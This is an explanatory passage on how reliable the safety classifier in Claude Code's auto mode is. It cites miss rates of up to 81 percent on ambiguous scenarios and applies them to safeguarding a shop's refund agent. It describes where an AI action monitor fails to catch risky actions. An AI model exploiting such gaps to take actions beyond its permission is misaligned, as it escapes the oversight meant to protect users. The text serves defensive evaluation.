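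Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an independent test found a miss rate of 81 percent on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The miss rates of 11, 17 and 81 percent come from different sets of actions, so they don't contradict one another. An obviously dangerous command is easier to catch than one that is wrong only because the user meant something else.

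Anthropic says the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the surroundings. Anthropic still recommends using isolated environments. Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove this weakness, because a model can't supply information it hasn't been given.

The shop would need to retest a classifier trained on programmers' commands before relying on its error rates for the refund agent. The shop could first run the classifier alongside its employees, without letting it block anything, and compare the decisions of both with the refunds that later proved wrong. Until then, the server's limit on total refunds is a better safeguard against an overpayment than either the classifier or the employees, because it checks every call the same way.
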